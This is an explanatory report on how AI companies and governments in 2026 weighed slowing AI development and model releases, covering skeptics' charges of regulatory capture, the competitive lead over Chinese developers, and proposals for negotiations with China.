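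Skeptics can explain much of the timing. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said in *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (Burke, 2026) that the companies seemed to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Midterm elections and possible share sales were approaching. OpenAI was short of chips, and Anthropic slowed down after releasing a new model and listing its shares. On the day of Amodei's second essay, Sacks renewed his charge of regulatory capture, arguing that the proposed rules would impose fixed costs that large companies could absorb but makers of small, customized models could not.

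Self-interest doesn't explain everything, though. Anthropic moved more than 100 people away from building its models, and OpenAI kept its own researchers from using Astra, although commercial interest required neither step. The companies seem to have been most willing to slow down when the danger was inside the company and the commercial cost of waiting was low. The evidence can't show how long they would have waited if a long delay had meant losing customers to a rival.

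### China and other developers outside the circle

None of the four companies whose leaders spoke on 12 September is Chinese. Berkowitz wrote that nobody in China was having a similar moment of doubt. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

Amodei accepts part of this argument. He wrote in September that the lead American companies have over authoritarian countries, chiefly China, limits how far democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than that, he argued, Chinese projects will pull ahead and create a serious risk to national security. He and Bessent disagree about whether the lead is large enough to allow any slowdown.

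In his second essay, he wrote that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If Chinese developers do not slow down, a six-month lead would disappear after just over four six-week delays, and a twelve-month lead after fewer than nine. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months, which would allow only two such delays.

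These figures also create a problem for his larger plan. In the first essay he hoped slowing down might gain "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. By his own estimate, the American lead is a year at most. Unless Chinese developers slowed down too, the companies could not gain that much time by pacing among themselves, even if they all kept their word.

Amodei therefore wants negotiations with China. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reported that he thinks a ban on a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be the easiest to agree on. Testing models before release would be harder, and a limit on how fast AI can improve itself would be harder still. A ban on dangerous uses would not affect release dates. In a small step toward cooperation, the White House has announced a hotline with China for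 reporting AI incidents.

China's progress limits some kinds of restraint more than others. An American company that slows its training gives up part of its research lead, while one that finishes a model and keeps it private gives up customers but, as Patel noted, not necessarily its technical lead. Keeping the model private also prevents competitors from learning from its answers. A government that worries mainly about losing the race to China therefore has less reason to object to a delayed release than to delayed training.

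Delaying a release gives defenders a head start, which would end if a Chinese developer published an equally dangerous model. If the Chinese developer took six months to do so, Anthropic's 63-day restriction on Mythos-class models used about a third of that time.
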